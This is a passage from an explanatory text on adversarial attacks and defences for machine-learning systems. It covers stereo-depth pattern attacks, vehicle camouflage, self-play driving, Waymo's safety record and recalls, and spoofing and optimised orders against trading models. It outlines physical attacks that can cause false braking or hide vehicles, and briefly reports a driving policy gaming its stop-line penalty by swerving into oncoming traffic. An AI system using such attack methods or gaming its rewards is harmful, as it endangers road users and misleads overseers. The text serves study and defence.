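A later attack also made a vehicle brake, this time by corrupting its estimate of distance. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and an object appears at slightly different positions in the two images. Software matches the points in one image with those in the other and calculates the distance from the shift between them:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here *Z* is the distance, *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the lenses and *d* is the shift in pixels. A larger shift means a closer object.

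Repeating patterns make the matching ambiguous, because a stripe in one image looks like several stripes in the other. Suppose *fB* is 120 and an obstacle is 12 metres away, so the correct shift is 10 pixels. If stripes on the obstacle repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5 and 15 pixels match about as well, but they would put the obstacle at 24 and 8 metres respectively.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to control the estimated distance to real obstacles without any adversarial machine learning. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one camera, the ZED2, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

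Repetition alone doesn't always fool stereo depth estimation. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration, so whether a pattern works may depend on its exact spacing in the images.

In a driving test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Projecting it for half a second could trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. They showed in the CARLA simulator that the attack is feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

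Given the false distance, braking is the right response. At 40 km/h, a car reaches a stationary obstacle 20 metres away in 1.8 seconds. If the obstacle appears 12 metres closer than it is, the car seems to have only 0.7 seconds. A car that waited another second for confirmation would avoid the false alarm but would hit a real obstacle 8 metres away. The controllers and rules that resisted false steering in the Carnegie Mellon study would therefore help little here.

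State-of-the-art defences failed against the attack. The researchers propose a defence that uses the similarity scores from the matching process. An ordinary object usually has one clear best match, while a repeating pattern has several that are almost as good, so the scores can reveal that a distance is unreliable. For standard algorithms, the researchers changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance. They modified neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, but an adaptive attack by outsiders would be a harder test.

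The defence could be useful even if nobody attacks a stereo camera. In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), lead researcher Sara Rampazzi points out that the same errors can occur naturally, because a fence or any other row of evenly spaced objects can confuse the matching. She also warns that an unexpected hard brake endangers the vehicles behind.

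### Retraining against a camouflaged car

Adversarial training has had some success against a different attack on estimates of distance and position. Many cars combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above, and detect other vehicles on it. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a paint pattern that makes a vehicle disappear from this map.

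They optimised the pattern so that the map with the camouflaged car was as similar as possible to the map of the same scene without the car. They compared only the area around the car, which takes up about 3% of the map, because the rest would have dominated the comparison. When they compared the whole map instead, the attack had almost no effect.

The researchers also printed the camouflage, stuck it on a full-size Audi, and photographed the car with six cameras. The model they had optimised the camouflage against missed the camouflaged car in 49.6% of the views where it had detected the car in normal paint. For three other models, the average was 51.2%. Simple filters did not help, and strong image compression made the attack more effective in simulation.

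To defend the models, Lyu and colleagues trained them further on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car, with different camera arrangements from those in the test. The table shows average precision in simulation for five versions of the detector they attacked.

| Detector | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.8 | 19.1 | 61.5 |
| Small | 72.1 | 28.5 | 47.9 |
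| Tiny | 51.4 | 38.1 | 41.6 |
| Base, also trained to map the scene | 75.0 | 32.9 | 68.3 |
| Small, also trained to map the scene | 63.4 | 33.1 | 59.9 |

The base detector recovered almost completely, while the small one regained less than half of what it had lost. But the detectors were tested on the same attack they had just trained on, and a detector could pass that test by learning to treat the camouflage pattern as a sign of a car. The researchers did not optimise new camouflage against the retrained detectors. In Go, defences that had looked nearly perfect failed when new attacks were optimised against them.

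Some of the recovery probably came from extra training on simulated images of this car rather than from robustness to camouflage. One of the three other models, which mark the area covered by vehicles, scored 50.9 on normally painted cars before retraining and 61.4 on camouflaged cars afterwards. Resistance to camouflage can't explain a score above the original one. The tests also measured only detection, and no car had to drive around the camouflaged vehicle.

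### Training among dangerous drivers

Another kind of adversarial training targets the planner, or driving policy, which is the part of the system that decides how to drive. Developers generate traffic, rather than altered images, to try to make the policy crash. They then train the policy to cope with that traffic and repeat the process.

It is hard to keep the generated traffic dangerous but survivable. If another car can ram the policy's car at will, the policy can learn nothing except perhaps to avoid driving altogether. CARLA's tests have a mild version of this problem, since some pedestrians and cyclists dart into the road without reacting to the car's attempt to avoid them. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, argue that avoiding such collisions would require training a policy far too narrowly on those scenes.

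Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple, produces dangerous traffic without anyone designing it. Up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share a world, and one network of six million parameters controls all of them. Each road user is rewarded for reaching its goal and penalised for offences such as collisions and running red lights. The weights of these rewards and penalties vary at random, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few may drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights only for the road user it is controlling at that moment, so it has to learn to handle other drivers whose intentions it cannot observe.

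A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000. Most driving was uneventful, so training discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those in which an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected.

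The policy then beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without having trained on any of them or on human driving data. On one benchmark, built from recordings of real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged five of the collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents.

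That last figure does not measure safety on a real road. All the simulated traffic was made up of copies of the same policy, set to drive safely, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly from the simulator, so the test involved no camera that could be fooled.

None of these tests included a deliberate attacker. Gigaflow's reckless drivers pursue their own goals and gain nothing by making someone else crash, so the results are evidence only of robustness to unusual traffic. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that in self-play the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, but in Go, self-play still left strong programs vulnerable to an opponent trained to beat them. Training an opponent against a finished driving policy, with limits on how the opponent may drive, would show whether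 the policy has the same weakness.

Later results on self-play are mixed even without attackers. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained among up to ten copies of itself did about as well on six closed-loop evaluations as one trained among recorded and rule-based traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can teach "effective but alien driving conventions" incompatible with people.

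Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they want to use them in a real car. On three sets of CARLA routes, their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth the size and had much less training, so this was not a strict replication. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. The training simulator penalised cars for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the car's own lane. The policy also ran many stop signs, because nothing in its training rewarded stopping at them when the road was clear.

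Newer systems extend self-play to driving from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trains a teacher that receives exact positions, then trains a student to make the same decisions from images. This reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than training the student directly by trial and error. However, patches and camouflage can again affect a policy that depends on images, and practice with reckless drivers does not prepare it for them.

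### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor protects a car only if the attack that fools the first is unlikely to fool the second as well. For sensors A and B, the chance that an attack fools both is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\, P(B \mid A)$$

where the last factor is the chance that B fails given that A has failed. A patch on the road has no effect on GPS, so this factor was practically zero for TCP's override rule, and the rule worked. When several cameras view the same camouflaged car, the factor can be high. More cameras may still help against small attacks. In simulation, an earlier patch attack barely reduced detection from several cameras, from 61.8 to 60.1, although Lyu and colleagues did not optimise that patch again for their test.

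Two sensors can't protect against every attack at once, even if they are fully independent. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of fooling each sensor, either by hiding a real obstacle or by creating a false one. The designer has to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree.

| When the car brakes | Chance of missing a real obstacle | Chance of braking for a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, when it reports an obstacle | 20% | 20% |
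| Two sensors, when either reports one | 4% | 36% |
| Two sensors, only when both report one | 36% | 4% |
| Three sensors, when at least two report one | 10% | 10% |

Hitting an obstacle is usually worse than stopping for nothing, so a designer with two sensors has good reason to let either one trigger the brakes. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide an object but easier to cause a false stop, as does a car's memory of signs. Adding a third sensor reduces both risks, but it requires more hardware, and the designer must find three sensors that fail independently.

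Adding lidar to cameras does not necessarily remove the stereo weakness. Painted stripes should not change the travel time of a laser pulse, but Rampazzi's team also found the weakness in a model that combines stereo images with lidar. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research on physical objects that evade lidar, and on others that evade models combining several sensors. A network that blends data from two sensors can carry an error in one into the combined estimate. Keeping the lidar and camera distances separate and comparing them would at least expose the conflict, but the car would still have to decide within a fraction of a second which to trust.

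## Driverless taxis in service: reliability measured on the road

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Its record shows how often a complete driving system fails in ordinary traffic, which no simulator can establish. Nobody has solved adversarial robustness for the kinds of model that interpret camera images. If Waymo's cars are reliable anyway, a driving system can be reliable without a solution, at least while few people attack the system.

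### The crash comparison

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on all roads except freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Both the Waymo and human figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

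| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent and the human rate were known exactly. The latter is reasonable because that rate is based on billions of miles. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because there were only three. A fleet that averaged anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three.

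Waymo did this analysis itself, but used crash reports that the law requires and anyone can check. Its researchers had earlier applied the same method to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, independently reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little,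 its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

IIHS criticized the data more than the cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. The researchers also had to judge from short descriptions which crashes were serious enough to count. They concluded that the federal reporting system could not monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

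Waymo's own comparison has other weaknesses. The benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive one. It also includes older cars, although this seems to matter little, because Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. None of the cities gets much snow. The count of serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Three more serious crashes would double Waymo's rate, but it would still be about 90% below the benchmark.

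Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and the reduction for this type was only 48%. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so the figures do not show how many of these crashes happened because its car braked unnecessarily. The figures also exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as a collision between two vehicles swerving around it. The police data omit untouched vehicles too, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves out some of the harm that unnecessary braking could cause.

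Errors in the benchmark are unlikely to reverse the result. Even if the benchmark were double the true rate, human drivers would still have had about 29 serious crashes, compared with Waymo's three.

### Recalls over school buses, floods and closed lanes

Crash statistics miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Several such failures led Waymo to issue recalls in 2025 and 2026. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars, so it can usually carry out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

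In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for school buses, then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it began to treat cars as being in the bus's way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This was a software fault, since neither the buses nor the roads had changed and nobody had interfered with the cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

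Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later, Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 school-bus violations that Austin's school district had documented (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the work was complete (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The cause of the later incidents has not been established.

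The flood recall concerned a bad decision after a correct detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Floods are rare in everyday driving, so distribution shift is part of the explanation. But the car had recognised the danger, so training its perception models to resist attacks would not have helped. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It also recalled 3,791 cars.

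Freeway construction zones caused more persistent trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to the report, the cars may have failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Failing to recognise a zone is a distribution-shift error, because cones and temporary signs can change a familiar road in many ways. Giving other hazards too much priority is a decision-making fault. Training on many artificial cone layouts might reduce recognition errors but would not correct the decision-making fault.

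Waymo updated its software in June and returned to the freeways, but its cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that none caused a collision or injury. California barred the cars from its freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the state acted because earlier corrective measures had not prevented further incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not include these failures.

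A second recall, filed the same day, followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. This ordinary obstruction had much the same effect as a hiding attack. The production cars that kept a stop sign in memory after it disappeared from view had a partial defence against this type of error, and a driving system needs a similar memory for an officer's signals.

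### What miles without a death can prove

Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries because they are so rare per mile. Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at an average rate of λ per mile, independently of each other. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is

$$P(\text{no fatal crash}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would still occur 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

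$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

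Waymo's 271.3 million miles would therefore fall just short even if none of its three serious crashes had been fatal. The company does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Waymo also advises against using the national average, which is a poor benchmark for a city taxi because it includes rural roads and freeways.

The formula also assumes that the system does not change while the miles accumulate, but Waymo's total combines many software releases. At five million miles a week, a single release would take more than a year to reach 275 million miles, and developers normally replace it long before then. The school-bus fault appeared with a single release, so a good record under earlier software could not rule it out.

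### Failures that an attacker selects

An overall crash rate is an average over situations:

$$\lambda = \sum_s p(s)\, f(s)$$

Here *p*(*s*) is how often situation *s* occurs per mile, and *f*(*s*) is the chance that the car has a fatal crash in it. Driving more miles gives a better estimate of this sum, but only for the situations that ordinary traffic produces in their usual proportions, and an attacker changes those proportions.

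Suppose one unusual arrangement of objects beside the road always causes a fatal crash but arises by chance only once in ten billion miles. It would add 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles, less than 1% of the American average. A fleet that drives 275 million miles would have about a 97% chance of never encountering it. But someone who discovered the arrangement and could build it would be able to cause a fatal crash the next time one of the cars drove past.

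So a bound of 3/*n* says almost nothing about safety under attack, however large *n* becomes.

### The same weakness in every car

Human drivers have different weaknesses, but cars running the same software share theirs, so a whole fleet can fail at once. Suppose any given weakness has a 0.1% chance of being present in a driver. Among 4,488 people with independent habits, about four or five would have it on average, and the chance that all of them did would be practically zero. The average is the same for a fleet of 4,488 identical cars, but there is a 99.9% chance that none has the weakness and a 0.1% chance that every car does.

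In its recall reports, Waymo estimates that 100% of the recalled cars have the defect. Seven cars entered a construction zone on the same day, which shows how a shared weakness can produce a cluster of errors. Such clusters also make the confidence intervals for crash rates too narrow, because the intervals are calculated as if crashes happen independently.

Shared software helps attackers, because an attack that works on one car will probably work on others with the same software and sensors. An attacker may also be able to test it first by hailing a taxi. Shared software helps the defender too. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to the whole fleet in a day, much faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in thousands of human drivers.

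### Whether attackers will appear

The recall reports and crash figures contain no confirmed adversarial-example attack on a car in service. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because these records would probably not reveal one. Waymo sorts crashes into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections or with cyclists, and has no type for deliberate manipulation. If a printed patch caused a car to miss a sign, the error would look like any other missed sign.

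One view is that adversarial attacks are rare because people who want to harm or stop a car have easier methods. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, and in June 2025 people set several Waymo cars on fire during protests in Los Angeles. Neither required knowledge of machine learning. An adversarial patch takes expertise, may not work on a commercial car, and usually earns the attacker nothing. Defences can also reduce accuracy in ordinary use, as they did in image classifiers. On this view, developers will save more lives by improving how cars handle school buses, floods and construction zones than by defending against adversarial attacks.

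The opposing view is that the lack of attacks reflects present incentives, which can change quickly. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,791 cars in the May 2026 recall to 4,488 in November, and a larger fleet is a more valuable target. Eleven incidents without a collision and an attempt to pass a police roadblock led Waymo to suspend its freeway service nationwide. An extortionist or dishonest competitor who could provoke similar incidents at will might profit from the threat alone, without hurting anyone. Carlini and colleagues' remark that attackers have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars may become less true as operators have more revenue to lose.

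On this record, the first view is the better guide to current priorities, since every failure in these recalls happened without a known attacker. Waymo's cars have had much lower injury rates than human drivers even though adversarial robustness remains unsolved. But attacks appear to have been rare on the streets where the cars drove, so the record is not evidence of how they would perform if attacks became more common.

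Some measures are worthwhile on either view, especially detecting new failures early and being able to stop or update the fleet quickly. Waymo responded to the flood in less than a day, but it started the software update for school buses 44 days after the first known incident of autumn 2025. An attacker who had found an equally repeatable weakness could have exploited it throughout that time.

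## Trading models: manipulated orders and training against an adversary

A trader who misleads a rival's model can profit within seconds, whereas few people gain anything by fooling a driverless taxi. Orders on an exchange become data for everyone else's models, so an attacker can change what those models receive by placing orders, without access to a rival's computers.

### Predicting prices from the order book

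An exchange's limit order book lists the buy and sell orders still waiting for a match. A buy order, or bid, sets the highest price the trader will pay, and a sell order, or offer, sets the lowest price the trader will accept. If a new order matches one on the other side, the exchange executes the trade at once. Otherwise the order waits in the book until another order matches it or its owner cancels it.

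The book gives clues about where the price will go next. If far more shares are waiting at the highest bid than at the lowest offer, the offers will probably run out first and the price will rise. A common measure of this is the imbalance,

$$I = \frac{B - S}{B + S}$$

where *B* is the number of shares bid at the highest bid price and *S* is the number offered at the lowest offer price. With 1,000 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0. If someone adds a bid for 200 shares, it becomes 200/2,200, or about 0.09. Nothing has traded, and the new bid may disappear a moment later.

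Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, tested this measure on ten Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014. They used logistic regression, which converts the imbalance into a probability that the next price change will be upwards:

$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bI)}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* come from past data. The method improved predictions of the next move by 50% to 60% for stocks priced below $50 and by 10% to 30% for stocks priced above $100, compared with assuming that the imbalance is uninformative.

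Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 2. The 200-share bid then increases the predicted chance of a rise from 50% to 54.5%. This small change is enough to trigger a program that buys whenever the chance exceeds 54%.

### Spoofing as an adversarial attack

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. A spoofer who wants to sell at a higher price places large bids, waits for other traders to respond to the apparent demand, sells to them, and cancels the bids. One alleged case took 0.6 seconds. The United States outlawed spoofing in 2010. Michael Coscia, whose trading algorithm placed such orders, later received a three-year prison sentence, according to the National Law Review.

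A spoof order fits the definition of an adversarial example because the spoofer chooses it to make a model err. The spoofer has less control than an attacker who alters a digital image. He can add and cancel his own orders but can't remove anyone else's, and another trader may fill a spoof order before the spoofer cancels it.

To reduce that risk, spoofers usually place their orders slightly behind the best price. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) derives conditions under which spoofing is profitable, and finds it more likely deeper in the book, where orders are less likely to trade. The simple imbalance formula ignores such orders because it counts only shares at the best prices. A model that uses more of the book has more information, but also more inputs that a spoofer can change at low risk.

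Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimated how often opportunities for spoofing arise on cryptocurrency exchanges. They trained a neural network to predict how the price responds to an order, given its size and its distance from the best price, and used it to calculate a spoofer's expected gain. Of the large orders that traders submitted between 4 and 7 December 2024, 31% could have spoofed the market. This figure does not show how many of those traders meant to deceive anyone.

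### Optimised orders

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, used an optimiser to choose which orders to place. They trained models on Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. For each hundredth of a second, they combined the ten best bid prices and ten best offer prices into a single average, weighted by the number of shares at each price. A model received one minute of these averages, or 6,000 numbers, and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

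The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Profitable price predictors typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points, so this small margin may still be useful.

In the first test, the attacker could add orders at any of the twenty price levels. Each order stayed in the simulated book until a trade took place at its price. As in PGD, the optimiser followed the model's gradients. It stopped when the model made a mistake or when filling all the orders would have required more than $100,000. The table shows the results for Ford.

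| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with random orders | Accuracy with optimised orders | Fooled by precomputed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | 11.9% |
| Multi-layer network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | 40.5% |

Successful attacks on the multi-layer network used orders worth about $24,000 on average, or 0.4% of the shares in the book. The random orders, worth over $2 million, did far less damage, probably for the same reason as in the linear example at the start.

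The attacks cost less than $1 on average, excluding trading fees. Few of the orders were filled in such a short time, and when they were, the attacker gained from later price movements about as often as he lost.

Nvidia stock was much harder to attack than Ford stock. Nvidia shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and their trading volume was about a fifth of Ford's, so an attacker could change the average only in coarse steps. The attack reduced the accuracy of the multi-layer model for Nvidia by 8 percentage points, compared with 29 for Ford.

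This first attack assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights, the correct prediction and the whole minute of market data in advance. Goldblum and colleagues call that scenario entirely unrealistic and use it only to look for weaknesses. Their second attack drops all three assumptions. They computed one fixed sequence of orders that pushed predictions on past data towards a chosen answer, then replayed it on later data and against other models.

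The last column of the table shows how often a sequence computed on the multi-layer network produced the chosen answer, counting only inputs from other classes that the model had classified correctly. The sequence worked even better on the LSTM, a network that processes data step by step, than on the network it was designed for. The LSTM had seemed more robust than the multi-layer network under the first attack, but probably only because its gradients were hard to follow, as with some of the failed defences for image classifiers.

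Some of the optimised order sequences resembled ordinary spoofing, with most orders placed far from the best price. Others alternated between the two sides of the book to create a brief dip in the average, after which the model predicted a rebound.

Goldblum and colleagues did not test any defence or measure whether the attacker could profit from the errors. In their simulation, other traders do not react to the attacker's orders. The victim models also predict only slightly better than chance, so many of their predictions are presumably low-confidence and easy to change. A firm that trades only on its model's most confident predictions might be harder to fool.

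### Altered price data

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, studied an attacker who changes price data on its way to the trader. The attacker could be a dishonest broker, or an intruder in the broker's systems or on the connection between the broker and a trading program.

Researchers trained three neural networks on minute-by-minute prices of large American companies from late 2017. Each network used 25 minutes of prices and volumes to predict whether the share price would be higher or lower five minutes later. On later data, the networks were right 66% to 68% of the time. The attacker computed one fixed pattern of small price changes from three days of trading in January 2018 and added it to the data over the following six weeks.

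The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or 3.6 cents for a typical $141 share. With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Without it, they would probably have predicted a rise about half the time, since half of the test cases were real rises. Random changes of the same size shifted the proportion of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points. The attack was weakest in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply and the pattern from calmer days no longer fitted.

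Patterns computed on one network produced the false prediction 93% to 95% of the time on the other two. This is a weak test of transfer because all three networks used the same code to prepare their data, which Nehemya and colleagues think probably explains the result. The result therefore supports their warning about traders who copy the same open-source program better than it supports any claim about independently built systems.

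They tried three defences, and gave the defender the unrealistic advantage of knowing the attack pattern in advance:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Detector that flags altered data | A simple detector missed the altered data, while a neural network found more of it but raised many false alarms |
| Retraining on altered data | With 40% altered data, false "rise" predictions fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on normal data fell from almost 70% to just under 60% |
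| Comparing prices from several brokers | Not tested in an experiment; costs more, and honest feeds can differ because of delays and errors |

Nehemya and colleagues' experiment is too limited to support their conclusion that adversarial retraining is unsuitable for trading, because they retrained finished models on one fixed pattern rather than generating new attacks throughout training. But it does show why losing accuracy to gain robustness matters so much in trading. An image classifier that drops from 95% to 85% accuracy is still useful, but a trading model that drops by ten points may have lost most of its advantage over random guessing.

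Comparing feeds is the more promising defence, because the attacker would have to alter several independent sources in the same way. The changes can also be large relative to the gap between the best bid and the best offer. In data that Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) used for *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, that gap averaged about 0.012% of the price of Google's stock, so a change of 0.02% could move a reported price outside the range in which anyone was trading, which a second feed would reveal.

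### When the attacker has to trade

Goldblum and colleagues assume realistic access, since any trader can place orders, but their simulated market does not respond to those orders. Nehemya and colleagues' attacker controls the predictions much better, but must first break into a data feed or corrupt a broker, and someone with that much access may have simpler ways to steal.

Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, put an attacker into a simulated market where other traders respond. The victim was a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. This market maker adjusted its prices according to the imbalance between buy and sell orders in the order book. The attacker didn't know that rule, so it trained its own model to predict the next price move, computed an attack on that model, and converted the result into orders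 in the simulated market.

That last step is difficult because the computed attack may require fewer shares at some price, and the attacker can't delete other people's orders. Miot's attacker placed an order on the opposite side instead. On average, the market maker earned 67% of its normal profit with the attacker present and 71% with a trader who placed random orders, so nearly all the damage came from having extra orders in the book rather than from how they were chosen. The attacker also lost about 50,000 units of the simulation's currency on average. Similarly, patches for street signs worked much less well on production cars than on research models.

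Human-designed spoofing works in simulated markets, though its profits can be modest. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated markets with 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Some used the order book to estimate which prices others would accept, and some ignored it. A spoofer placed large false bids just below the best bid.

Prices rose in every market the researchers tested. In the smaller markets, the traders who read the order book lost an average of 184 units of value as a group, while those who ignored it gained 19. In a separate test, the researchers compared a trader who bought low and sold high with one who also spoofed. Spoofing raised the average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger ones.

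*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) reports the same pattern in a market of about a thousand simulated traders, ten of whom predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Spoofing harmed those ten, and larger false orders harmed them more, up to a limit.

A trader could avoid being misled by spoofing by ignoring the order book, but would usually lose useful information. When Wang, Hoang and colleagues let the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer read the book, but in most markets some still did because it remained worthwhile despite the manipulation.

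### Hiding or ignoring part of the book

Individual spoofers are hard to catch because honest traders also cancel orders often. Wang, Hoang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, and that the median order lasts less than a second. They therefore looked for defences that do not depend on proving anyone's intent.

In the first approach, the exchange hides the best one or more price levels on each side of the book. A spoofer then has to place false orders further from the best price, where they have less influence, and can't tell as easily whether those orders are about to be filled. Hiding one or two levels reduced spoofing and left ordinary traders better off in markets where the underlying value changed moderately. Where it changed sharply, traders lost more from the missing information than they had from spoofing. A spoofer could probe for the hidden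 prices with small orders, but the effort and the risk of unwanted trades generally outweighed the gain.

In the second defence, individual traders ignore orders at one chosen price level. Traders who ignored the level where false orders usually appeared did about as well as before in markets without spoofing, and no longer lost significantly when spoofing occurred. Small adjustments to their own prices raised traders' profits but did not make them more robust to spoofing.

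These results are encouraging because the traders and the spoofer could both change their strategies, as an adaptive attack requires, but they could choose only from a short list written by the researchers. A spoofer trained against the finished defences, like the adversaries in Go, would be a harder test.

### A market maker that trains against the market

Even when nobody is spoofing, a market maker that has just bought shares loses money if the price falls before it can sell them. How much of this risk it should accept depends on how prices and orders behave, which it knows only approximately.

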